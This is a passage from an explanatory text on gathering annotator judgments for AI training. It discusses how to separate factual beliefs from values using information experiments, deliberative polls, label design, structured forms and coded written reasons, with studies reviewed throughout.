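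Some information changes views on immigration too. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) gave Americans five facts about immigrants' characteristics as well as their number, and Republicans became more supportive of immigration. When facts are given together, nobody can tell which one made the difference. A developer could start by giving several facts together to find out whether any of them matter, then test them separately if they do.

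Reviews suggest that giving people information usually has only small effects on their verdicts. *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization* (Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom, 2024) collected 59 studies of whether telling people facts about society, such as how unequal incomes are, changes their support for redistribution. Of 185 results, 63% showed no statistically significant effect, 42 showed an increase in support and 26 showed a decrease. Some of that 63% may be real effects that the studies were too small to detect. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* (Ciani and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by averaging the sizes of the effects, and found only a small average effect on demand for redistribution.

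Information rarely brought opposing groups closer together. Marino and colleagues' review covered 403 comparisons between groups, such as left and right or rich and poor. The gap between the groups didn't change in 78% of the comparisons, widened in 12%, and narrowed in 10%. Most of the information was about inequality, so these figures may not apply to questions about chatbots, on which people may have weaker opinions.

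### Why a verdict might not move

The simplest explanation is that the belief never affected the attitude. People may dislike immigration for other reasons and then guess a high number because it fits their dislike. Some beliefs are also too unstable to support a lasting attitude. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* reports that Americans' perceptions of the other party swing so much over time that they are unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. In experiments with 2,846 people, changing those perceptions had no consistent effect on hostility.

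A different belief may have mattered instead. In the six-country survey, the perceived number of immigrants was unrelated to support for immigration once Alesina and colleagues controlled for other perceptions. The best predictor was the belief that immigrants take advantage of the welfare system, which a video about numbers doesn't address. So a developer should find out which beliefs correlate with the verdict before choosing what to correct. This uses correlation only to choose which belief to test in the experiment.

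People may also doubt the correction. After the video on numbers, only 27% of viewers gave an answer within one percentage point of the truth, up from 4% without it. Some had probably not paid attention, but those with the most extreme estimates tended to keep them. Marino and colleagues examined 119 pieces of information that researchers had given people, and only 33 came with a stated source. The researchers measured whether people's beliefs about the fact had changed for only 32 of the 119. Beliefs became more accurate in 31 of those 32 cases, so outright disbelief probably does not explain most of the null results.

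The hardest possibility to detect is that people accept the fact but change what they take it to mean. Jørgensen and Osmundsen (2020), in *Correcting Citizens' Misperceptions about non-Western Immigrants*, gave a representative sample of Danes correct figures on immigrants' numbers, crime and use of welfare. The participants updated their factual beliefs but interpreted the figures selectively, and their policy views stayed the same. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, found signs of the same thing among Americans who learned how many Mexican immigrants use welfare. People seemed to change their view of what was acceptable. For example, someone who objected because they thought half of immigrants were on welfare might learn that the true figure is far lower and decide that it is still too high.

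A developer can test for this by asking for a threshold before giving the fact, such as "What share of immigrants on welfare would be too high?" If someone says 30%, learns that the actual share is lower, and then names a lower threshold, the original threshold was not a stable value. The verdict probably comes from something else, and the developer should ask what that is before recording anything. But the person may have just thought harder about the question, so it helps to check whether people who received no information also change their thresholds.

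Two effects of the same information can also cancel out. A video that corrects viewers' beliefs about the number of immigrants also makes them think about immigration, and thinking about immigration made people in the six-country survey less generous. The usual remedy is an *active control group*, which gets different information on the same subject. For the phone ban, half of the annotators could read about a trial with a large effect and half about a trial with a small one, provided both trials are real. Both groups would then think about bullying equally, and only the size of the effect they read about would differ. At the end, the developer should show each group the other trial.

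### Deliberative polling

An information experiment tests the effect of a few facts chosen in advance. A *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people more time and a wider range of evidence. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send everyone in it briefing materials that advisers from opposing sides have checked. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree. At the end, they take the same survey again.

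In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. Another 844 people answered the same surveys without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two parties moved closer together on many of the policies that had divided them most, and that participants came to dislike the other party less. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

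These changes are far larger than those in most information experiments, but it is harder to say what caused them. A Democrat might have turned against the bonds after learning what they would cost, which is a change in factual belief. Or they might have heard someone argue that the money should go to poor families first, which may have changed their values. The comparison group shows that attending the event made a difference, but not which part of it did.

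A developer could separate the effect of information from the effect of discussion by adding a group that reads the briefing materials without meeting anyone. If their verdicts change as much as the deliberators' do, the information is probably responsible. If only the deliberators' verdicts change, the discussion mattered, though it could have worked by getting people to take the facts seriously. Asking everyone for their factual estimates and thresholds before and after would help show whether it did.

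In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method online with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who deliberated on how chatbots should give advice and interact with users. A company that pays for such an event has an interest in the outcome, so outsiders should control the briefing materials. The materials also go out of date quickly. Participants who read in 2023 about what chatbots could do might judge the chatbots of 2026 differently even if their values had not changed, so a developer should store the briefing and its date with the results.

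### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Deliberation is expensive, and some political scientists have tried to estimate what informed people would think without informing anyone. They use the answers of people who already know a lot to predict what others like them would say. For the phone ban, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask annotators for a verdict, some background details, and answers to a quiz about phones and bullying.
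2. Fit a regression that predicts approval from knowledge, background, and the two combined. The combined term allows knowledge to have different effects on different groups.
3. Set everyone's knowledge to the highest level and leave their background unchanged.
4. Calculate each person's predicted approval and average the results.

Suppose 40% of the annotators are parents, and the regression gives this result, where "knowledge" is 1 for people who pass the quiz and "parent" is 1 for parents, and both are otherwise 0:

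approval (%) = 45 + (25 × knowledge) − (5 × parent) − (5 × knowledge × parent)

| | Approve if they fail | Approve if they pass | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Others | 45% | 70% | 20% |

At present, 50% of each group approves, so overall approval is 50%. If everyone passed, overall approval would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 70% = 66%. Dropping everyone who failed would give about 64%, because parents would make up too much of the sample.

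Larry Bartels applied this approach to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each voter was. He estimated that sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have done with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus extended the approach to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) and found that estimated informed opinion sometimes differed substantially from the opinions surveys recorded.

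The main objection is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways the survey doesn't measure. People who pass the phone quiz may have read about the subject because they already worried about bullying. The regression would attribute their greater concern to knowledge and wrongly predict that others would share it after learning the facts. Controlling for income and education doesn't solve this, because two people with the same income and education can care about different things. A quiz on general political knowledge adds another problem, because someone can know who leads the Senate without knowing anything about phone bans.

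An information experiment can test the regression's estimate of how much knowledge changes approval. Suppose the regression predicts that learning the quiz answers would raise approval by 16 points, but teaching them to a random half of the annotators raises it by only 6. Much of the predicted rise then probably reflects other differences between people who know the answers and people who don't. The regression can still help find questions on which knowledge seems to matter, but it doesn't justify replacing anyone's recorded verdict.

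### Choosing and presenting the facts

Whoever picks the facts can influence the result without writing anything false. The organ survey described the benefits of payment, and a text about the risks to poor donors might have shifted people's answers the other way. A developer should ask people on opposing sides to nominate the facts they think are most important and to check the other side's facts for accuracy. A small trial survey can then show which of these facts annotators didn't know.

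If the evidence is contested, annotators should see the disagreement. Suppose one good trial found that phone bans cut threatening messages by 60%, and another found no change. Reporting only the 30% average would hide that nobody knows which result to expect. The developer can report both trials, say how they differed, and randomize their order. People tend to prefer the trial that suits them, so the developer should still ask annotators afterwards to estimate the effect.

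An AI model could explain the evidence and answer each annotator's questions. It could also ask what a person's verdict depends on, which might help avoid correcting a belief that doesn't affect the verdict. But annotators would then receive different information, and the model might persuade them by means other than evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Models persuaded people most when they packed their replies with factual claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, so a conversation full of them may not leave people better informed.

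Training a model on verdicts from annotators it informed adds a risk, because any mistake it made while informing them could return to it as their considered opinion. If a developer uses an AI to inform annotators at all, it should be a different model that relies on a fixed set of facts people have checked, and the developer should keep a record of every conversation. Comparing these annotators with others who read the same facts on a page would show whether the conversation itself changed verdicts.

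Even without an AI, it can be hard to tell informing from persuading. Alesina and colleagues also made a video about a day in the life of a hard-working immigrant, based on several news stories. It raised support for immigration by 0.071 standard deviations, about twice as much as the video with the true numbers. Viewers also became less likely to blame immigrants' poverty on a lack of effort. But one person's story is weak evidence about millions of people, and a film-maker could just as easily have found an immigrant who didn't work hard. A text is closer to persuasion if an equally truthful text with a different example would push people the other way.

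A developer can also look at annotators who already knew the fact. Suppose someone gave the phone ban a 0.5 chance before reading about the trial and still gives it 0.5 afterwards. If the text only informs, that person's verdict should stay the same. If many such people shift towards approval, and similar people who read nothing don't, the text is affecting them in some other way. It may have made bullying more vivid, or made approval seem like the answer the developer wanted.

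To reduce that last problem, Haaland and colleagues suggest contacting the same people later with what looks like an unrelated survey, and asking for their views without repeating the information. Someone who approved of the ban only to please the developer then has less reason to do so. People may also have forgotten the trial by then, so the later survey should ask for their estimate of the ban's chances as well as their verdict.

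## Labels and instructions for annotators

An annotation project may need labels for thousands of items, and annotators spend only seconds on most of them. The developer can't run an information experiment for every item but can choose the question. Suppose a block of flats bans aggressive dogs, and a developer wants a model to apply the ban to photos. Annotators could describe each dog ("Is this dog aggressive?"), give a verdict ("Does this dog break the rule?"), or do both. People describe the same dog differently when they know that a rule depends on the answer, so asking only for descriptions may not keep annotators' values out of the data, even if the developer is the one who applies the rule.

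### Facts and verdicts about the same items

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules, each forbidding three features, and collected 2,000 photos or comments for each rule. For every item, 20 people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer. The researchers turned the first group's answers into verdicts by counting any "yes" as a violation.

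| Rule for | Forbidden features | Extra violations implied by factual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in flats | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
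| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For all four rules, factual labels implied more violations than people found when they judged directly. The two methods should give the same result, since each rule depends only on the three features. They differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose factual labels were contentious.

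Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested how well the models predicted people's direct verdicts. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted violations for more items that people would have let pass. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

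### Why the labels differ

People who see only the features may lack context, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. The researchers therefore told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, but the gap remained. Among people who knew the rule, giving the verdict before or after assessing the features made no significant difference.

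Carelessness could account for part of the gap. An annotator who wrongly ticks each of three absent features one time in 20 will produce false violations for about 14% of acceptable items (1 − 0.95³). But carelessness probably doesn't explain all of it, because people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. They did not test this directly, but a little arithmetic shows how it could work. Someone who minds both kinds of mistake should call an item a violation only if

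probability that the feature is present > harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of a missed violation)

Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a dog is aggressive. If asked to describe the dog, they say "aggressive", because that is more likely than not. If asked whether the dog breaks a rule against aggressive dogs, they may need to be more certain. An annotator who thinks wrongly evicting a dog is twice as bad as missing an aggressive one should say "violation" only if they are more than 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%, sure. This annotator therefore answers "aggressive" to the first question and "no violation" to the second, with the same belief about the dog.

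A developer therefore can't safely compute a verdict from yes-or-no factual labels. Splitting the question shows which features people see, but not how sure they think someone should be before condemning. Asking for a probability might preserve more of the belief, though the study did not try this. Some of the features also aren't purely factual, since "well groomed", like "cruel", is a thick term that both describes and evaluates.

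The size of the gap will vary between projects. These annotators were online workers in the United States and Canada, and the researchers picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary photos. A developer that wants stricter enforcement than people's direct verdicts would give should say so in the rule, instead of getting strictness by accident from the way it worded the labels.

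### Inviting annotators' own views or imposing a standard

Labels depend on the instructions as well as the question. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *descriptive* instructions, which invite annotators to apply their own views, from *prescriptive* ones, which ask them to apply a single standard. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. If the instructions aren't clearly one or the other, the labels won't reliably show either what people think or how the policy applies.

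To illustrate the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

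Kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators choose one label about four times in five, two people labelling at random at that rate will agree about 67% of the time. Agreement of 74% then gives a kappa of (0.74 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 0.2.

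People given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal feelings, so they were probably using their own views too. A developer who tells annotators to use a two-sentence definition may wrongly assume they are applying the same standard.

Neither kind of instruction separates factual beliefs from values. An annotator may find a post hateful because they expect it to encourage violence, or because they think it is demeaning regardless of its effects. Annotators given detailed guidelines can apply the standard consistently (kappa = 0.78), but some of them may think the standard is wrong. Anyone who used these labels as evidence of public values would mostly be measuring the values of whoever wrote the guidelines.

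The two studies also use "descriptive" differently. Balagopalan and colleagues use it to mean a question about features. They count both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive because neither asks whether a post breaks a rule.

A project that collects both beliefs and values can combine the two kinds of instruction. For the phone ban, it could impose a definition of "threatening message", so that everyone forecasts the same thing, and then ask for each annotator's own forecast and verdict. When it imposes guidelines, it should also record which one the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotation projects usually lose this information. Two people who label a post hateful, one under a guideline on threats and the other under a guideline on slurs, may have seen different facts in it.

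### Separate columns for facts and verdicts

Asking for facts and verdicts separately can show where annotators disagree. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas for *Moral Safety in LLMs*, which tests whether models treat demographic groups fairly. The annotators used a spreadsheet with separate columns for different judgments. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a close friend and fellow teacher bullying students, and must report it or stay silent. The annotators chose an option, read a bad consequence of each, and chose again. They also said which option was better for the friend, leaving aside what was right.

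| Column | Kappa | Agreement between pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described | 0.92 | 94–98% |
| Whether the description of that person is positive, negative or neutral | 0.71 | 83–89% |
| What to do, before reading the consequences | 0.32 | 65–68% |
| What to do, after reading the consequences | 0.36 | 66–69% |

The annotators nearly always agreed about who would benefit, so differing beliefs about that can't explain most of their disagreement about what to do. The benefit column also couldn't have replaced the verdicts, because in 64 of the 100 dilemmas the person described plays a bad role and the right action is not the one that benefits them.

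The remaining disagreement could still be about facts rather than values, because the spreadsheet asked about only one kind of fact. Two annotators could agree that silence helps the friend and still disagree about whether a report would stop the bullying. Agreement barely rose after annotators read the same consequences, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer, and the study reports no check on whether they believed the stated consequences.

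A factual label can also be wrong even when agreement is high. In the bullying example, the consequence of silence is that a parent eventually discovers and reports the bullying. Silence is still labeled as good for the friend, who would presumably be in trouble too.

The sample is small. If two annotators agree on 66 of 100 dilemmas, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, or nearly 0.2 on kappa, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.36 could easily be chance. The gap between 0.92 and 0.36 is much too large to be chance. But three annotators can't represent a population, and one unusual annotator could change the results a great deal. The study is a useful example of how to lay out a spreadsheet, but it is weak evidence about how much moral disagreement in general comes from different factual beliefs.

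### Letting a model supply the facts

Writing out the possible consequences of thousands of items by hand would be slow. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, had language models do it, in an early system for deciding whether a chatbot should answer a request. For each request, the system lists everyone an answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It rates each effect as low likelihood (under 30%), medium (30–70%) or high (over 70%), and also rates how severe and how immediate it is. A separate formula then combines the effects:

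harmfulness = sum over effects of (weight of the action × weight of its likelihood × weight of its severity × weight of its immediacy)

The formula counts benefits as negative harm but gives them less weight. It has 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for kinds of harmful action, such as privacy violations. A developer can set the weights by hand to match a policy, or fit them to a group's labels. When Li and colleagues fitted them to 500 requests labelled harmful or harmless, a benefit counted about 8% as much as a harm, and unlikely effects counted for almost nothing. The finished system matched people's labels better than most specialised filters and about as well as GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

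Like the formula for combining beliefs and values, the design separates likelihoods from weights. The fitted weights are described as a measure of the labellers' safety values. But the system writes a single list of facts for everyone, so the weights also reflect any differences in what the labellers believe.

The phone ban shows the problem. Suppose a system of this kind rates the ban's chance of working as medium, say 0.5, and knows that annotators A and B both put lost freedom at 4. It then looks for the value *v* that each of them must place on preventing bullying:

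A approves, so 0.5 × *v* − 4 is positive, and *v* must be above 8.

B disapproves, so 0.5 × *v* − 4 is negative, and *v* must be below 8.

A and B both value preventing bullying at 10, and B just doubts that the ban will work, but a developer would conclude that A cares more about bullying. To avoid this mistake, the developer can ask each annotator how likely the most important effects are, and use those answers instead of the system's own ratings when fitting that person's weights.

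Li and some of the same collaborators followed this work with *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset designed to study disagreement. In it, 100 Americans each rated the same 150 requests, many of them borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). When the researchers fitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to each person separately, its predictions of that person's ratings were off by 31 points on average, compared with 36 points when they fitted one set of weights to the average ratings. GPT-5 did better than either version, with an error of about 20 points, when it was shown 100 of a person's own ratings as examples.

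Personal weights do help, but we can't tell from these results whether the weights capture people's values. The researchers measured the raters' values, moral concerns, empathy and familiarity with AI, among other traits, but they describe no measure of how likely the raters thought each harm was. People with more experience of online toxicity, for example, tended to give higher ratings. They may mind the same harm more, or they may have learned how often a nasty request leads to real harm.

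### Statistical models of disagreement

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a statistical model to try to separate real disagreement between groups from careless labelling after the labels have been collected. The model assumes that each group, such as parents or non-parents, has one true label for each item. It also assumes that an annotator either gives their group's label or answers without regard to it, and it estimates how often each annotator does each.

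In tests on simulated data, where the researchers knew the right answers, the model recovered the views of a minority group that majority voting would have erased. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one true label for everybody. But the model doesn't represent annotators' factual beliefs. If a parent often labels items differently from other parents because of more pessimistic forecasts, the model will tend to treat that parent's labels as noise. And if parents as a group expect bans to work and non-parents don't, the model will preserve the difference between the two groups' labels without showing that a trial could remove it.

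*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) sorts disagreement differently. If annotators are split on an item because their values differ, the dataset should preserve the split. If the item has too few labels to show what people think, the developer should collect more. The paper's model learns the average preference and the spread of preferences in separate parts, to keep the two cases separate. In tests on simulated data, it was substantially better than a standard method at ranking items by their need for more labels. A preliminary simulation with annotators left out of training suggested that the model could also help developers decide what to do with each item.

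Belief-driven disagreement fits neither category. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the phone ban. They all have the same values, but half have A's beliefs and half have B's. They split 500 to 500, and another 1,000 labels would give roughly the same split. Since the item has enough data, the only category left is value disagreement, although nobody's values differ. With just five labels, split three to two, a request for more might be justified, but the extra labels would only move the item from one wrong category to the other. The model needs a third option, which is to find out what the annotators believe.

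A better analysis of the same labels can't replace that option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, another ICML paper, by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, proves a limit for anonymous choices between two answers. An even split gives the same average whether half of the people firmly prefer each answer or everyone chooses at random, perhaps because they like both answers equally and the form has no way to record that.

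Asking the same people again later can distinguish firm preferences from random choices. People with firm preferences repeat their answers, while those who chose at random change theirs about half the time. Letting people abstain identifies those who have no preference between the two options. But A and B would both repeat their answers and neither would abstain, so even this design would record a lasting disagreement without showing that it comes from a forecast.

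Researchers have also sorted the causes of disagreement by reading the items. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists ten causes in four classes, including a class for underspecified tasks. When a request is vague, annotators have to fill in the missing facts themselves. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), annotators with different background knowledge can also reach different but reasonable answers when judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with no moral content. A developer can use such lists to spot items that need rewriting, but still has to ask annotators what they assumed.

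### A form for one item

The following form is a proposal, and no study has tested it as a whole. It begins with a short text:

*A secondary school is considering a rule that pupils must hand in their phones each morning and collect them at the end of the day. Pupils now send one another about 100 threatening messages a month. Count a message as threatening if it says or implies that someone will be hurt.*

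The table shows the questions and the answers that the four annotators from earlier examples would give. A and B have the same values, C minds the loss of freedom much less, and D cares little about preventing bullying.

| Question | Other options | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Should the school adopt the rule? | Can't choose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2. With the rule, how likely are threatening messages to fall by at least half within a year? | Don't know | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
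| 3. How likely is that without the rule? | Don't know | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. What else, good or bad, do you expect the rule to do? | Nothing | Less freedom | Less freedom | Less freedom | Less freedom |
| 5. Suppose the true answer to question 2 were the figure shown here. Should the school adopt the rule? | Can't choose; can't imagine that | No (10%) | Yes (70%) | No (2%) | No (70%) |
| 6. What is the lowest chance of success at which you would support the rule? | I would support it anyway; no chance would be enough | 40% | 40% | 5% | No chance would be enough |

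Questions 2 and 6 distinguish between annotators who give the same answer to question 1. Question 5 is a check on question 6, and the software should choose a figure that counts against the annotator's verdict. A final box could ask for a reason, though written reasons also have problems.

The answers to questions 2 and 6 also predict a verdict. When the prediction conflicts with the recorded verdict, the developer should keep the verdict and look for the cause. For example, an annotator who gives the rule a 70% chance of working and sets 40% as the threshold for a "yes" may still answer "no". They may have written under question 4 that the bullying will move to the walk home. Replacing their "no" with the predicted "yes" would repeat the mistake of computing verdicts from factual labels.

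Cost is the main objection to a form this long. Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $23,800 for some 480,000 sets of short answers, or five cents each, which pays for 15 seconds of work at their target wage of $12 an hour. If the longer form takes two minutes, it costs 40 cents, eight times as much. A developer could ask only question 1 for most items and use the whole form on those where people disagree. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to predict disagreement about the values behind an argument, which might help to pick such items in advance. The developer should also use the whole form on some items chosen at random, because a false belief that all the annotators share won't show up as disagreement. The same annotators should answer a small share of items again a few weeks later, to show which of their answers are stable.

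## Written reasons and interviews as evidence of values

Most questions on a form cover what the developer thought of in advance, but an annotator who can write freely may raise something else. Someone who opposes the phone ban might write, "My daughter texts me when she feels a seizure coming on." Few developers would offer that as an answer option, and without the written reason they might record the "no" as a vote for pupils' freedom.

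Reasons can also show that people on opposite sides want the same thing. Annotator A might write that the ban will stop pupils from getting threats, while annotator B might write that pupils will just get the threats at home.

But short written reasons are incomplete, so they are most useful for deciding what to ask next. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and they rarely say how likely they think something is or how much it matters. They may also give reasons that their verdict doesn't depend on, as many death penalty supporters did when they endorsed every argument on their side.

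### Coding one reason

Suppose an annotator approves of the phone ban and gives this reason:

*Kids send most of the nasty stuff during school hours and teachers never see it. They don't need a phone in class anyway. No child should be scared to come to school.*

A coder can split this into separate claims and ask whether two people who had seen all the same evidence could still disagree about each one.

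| Claim | Could evidence settle it? | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils send most of the nasty messages during school hours | Yes, once the coder has defined "nasty" | Factual belief |
| Teachers never see the messages | Yes | Factual belief |
| Pupils don't need a phone in class | Partly. Evidence can show what they use phones for, but not which uses count as needs | Mixed |
| No child should be scared to come to school | No | Value |
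| Unstated: the ban would stop the messages, not just delay them until the evening | Yes | Factual belief, supplied by the coder |

The verdict probably depends most on the last claim, which the annotator never wrote. The coder should mark it as a guess, because the annotator may have had something else in mind, such as that the ban would teach pupils better habits. Some claims, such as "a person exists from conception", are neither clearly factual nor clearly values and need a separate code.

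The coding doesn't measure how strongly the annotator holds these views. B, who opposes the ban, could sincerely write the same last sentence. The developer still has to turn the factual claims into questions with numerical answers, such as "What share of threatening messages do pupils send during school hours?"

### Reasons from an advice forum

The Moral Dilemma Dataset pairs verdicts with written reasons on a large scale. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built it from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers say whether they were in the wrong, and why. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because language models may have seen such posts in training, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language and kept only those it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776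 human judgments, about 32 each.

The researchers then compared the share of people who found each act acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. OpenAI's models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of ten models from several companies by 22. The models did well when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the error rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving the same verdict. The OpenAI models included o1 and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer models may do better.

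Russo and colleagues extracted only the values from the written reasons, using Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that can also extract rights and duties. This produced 3,783 expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". Software grouped similar expressions, GPT-4o-mini labelled the groups, and five people revised the result into a list of 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 81.6% of all the values in those reasons, compared with 35.2% for the top ten in people's reasons.

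This coding discards factual assumptions. In the paper's main example, someone with two children can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school and asks whether it is all right to refuse. One reply calls this wrong because family comes first and "This happens once in a lifetime." Only the first reason fits the list of 60 values, because the second is a factual claim. The person who wrote the reply might change their verdict if they learned that the brother could apply again next year.

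The researchers also removed the replies that most directly expressed doubts about the facts, those saying that a post didn't give enough information. These were one of three types of reply they left out (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The three types made up only 1.4% of judgments, but a developer who wants to know which facts matter should keep them.

Other researchers have made similar choices. The coding prompt for *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) lists the benefits and drawbacks of each option in a dilemma, and a model must name the one core value behind the option in at most four words. Many of the benefits and drawbacks are predictions, so the prompt contains factual beliefs that don't appear in the answer.

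Russo and colleagues also tried to make models' answers vary more like people's. Before each answer, they gave the model a few values to consider, chosen at random but weighted by how often people mention them on that topic. The average error fell from 22 points to 8. This does not establish that people split because they have different values, since any model that varies its answers when people are divided will score better on this measure. If people split evenly, a model that always gives the same verdict is off by 50 points, while one that tosses a coin is off by none.

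Variety alone can't explain the whole improvement, because the same method brought none when the researchers used the broad categories of moral foundations theory. But they don't describe a test that varied the facts instead, for example by telling the model half the time that the brother could get a loan. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the improvement how much of the human disagreement came from values.

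### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that people and models give for their verdicts. The study used 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an older collection, with 100 for each of five kinds of moral question. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each scenario, and seven models answered the same questions.

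Annotators who called an everyday act wrong ticked one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. When a scenario gave someone's excuse for not doing a duty, annotators said whether the excuse was reasonable and chose a main reason: the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, or the case was morally right or wrong. If they treated the case as moral, they could also tick any of the ten principles.

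The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority verdict 88–89% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other equally often, at 88%. They agreed much less about principles, which the researchers measured as:

overlap = number of principles that both chose ÷ number of principles that at least one chose

If one annotator ticks harm and respect, and another ticks harm and justice, the overlap is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. For questions with a single answer, the table gives the share of pairs that agreed.

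| Grounds | Two people | Two of the strongest models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles for excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main ground for excuses (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Ground for what someone deserves (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In one scenario, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says no, "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model chose "morally wrong". Across the excuse scenarios, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), and the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). This difference could produce opposite verdicts elsewhere. If the driver said, "No, because I gave money to charity this morning," someone who asks whether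 the excuse is relevant would reject it, but someone who responds to how good or bad the story sounds might accept it.

For data collection, the "two people" column matters more than the difference between people and models that Machidon and colleagues emphasise. Two people overlapped on principles only slightly more than a person and a model did. The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group might have agreed even less.

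The study was not designed to detect factual beliefs. The researchers avoided scenarios that depended only on what was factually plausible, and told annotators not to add facts of their own. Annotators still had to rely on some factual beliefs. In another scenario, a person is supposed to walk the dog soon but refuses because "I walked him yesterday". All three annotators called this reason irrelevant, presumably because they believe that dogs need a walk every day.

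### How reliable is the coding?

The overlap of 0.27 to 0.42 between annotators suggests that moral reasons are hard to code consistently. But the annotators were giving their own grounds, which can sincerely differ, so this doesn't test coding directly. Coders who classify the same written text might agree more often. Annotators agreed more, at 0.63 to 0.73, when they had to pick a single answer from a short list.

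For the Moral Dilemma Dataset, four of the five reviewers settled on the same list of 60 values, but they might still disagree about which values appear in a particular reply. The groups they started from were also poorly separated, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones.

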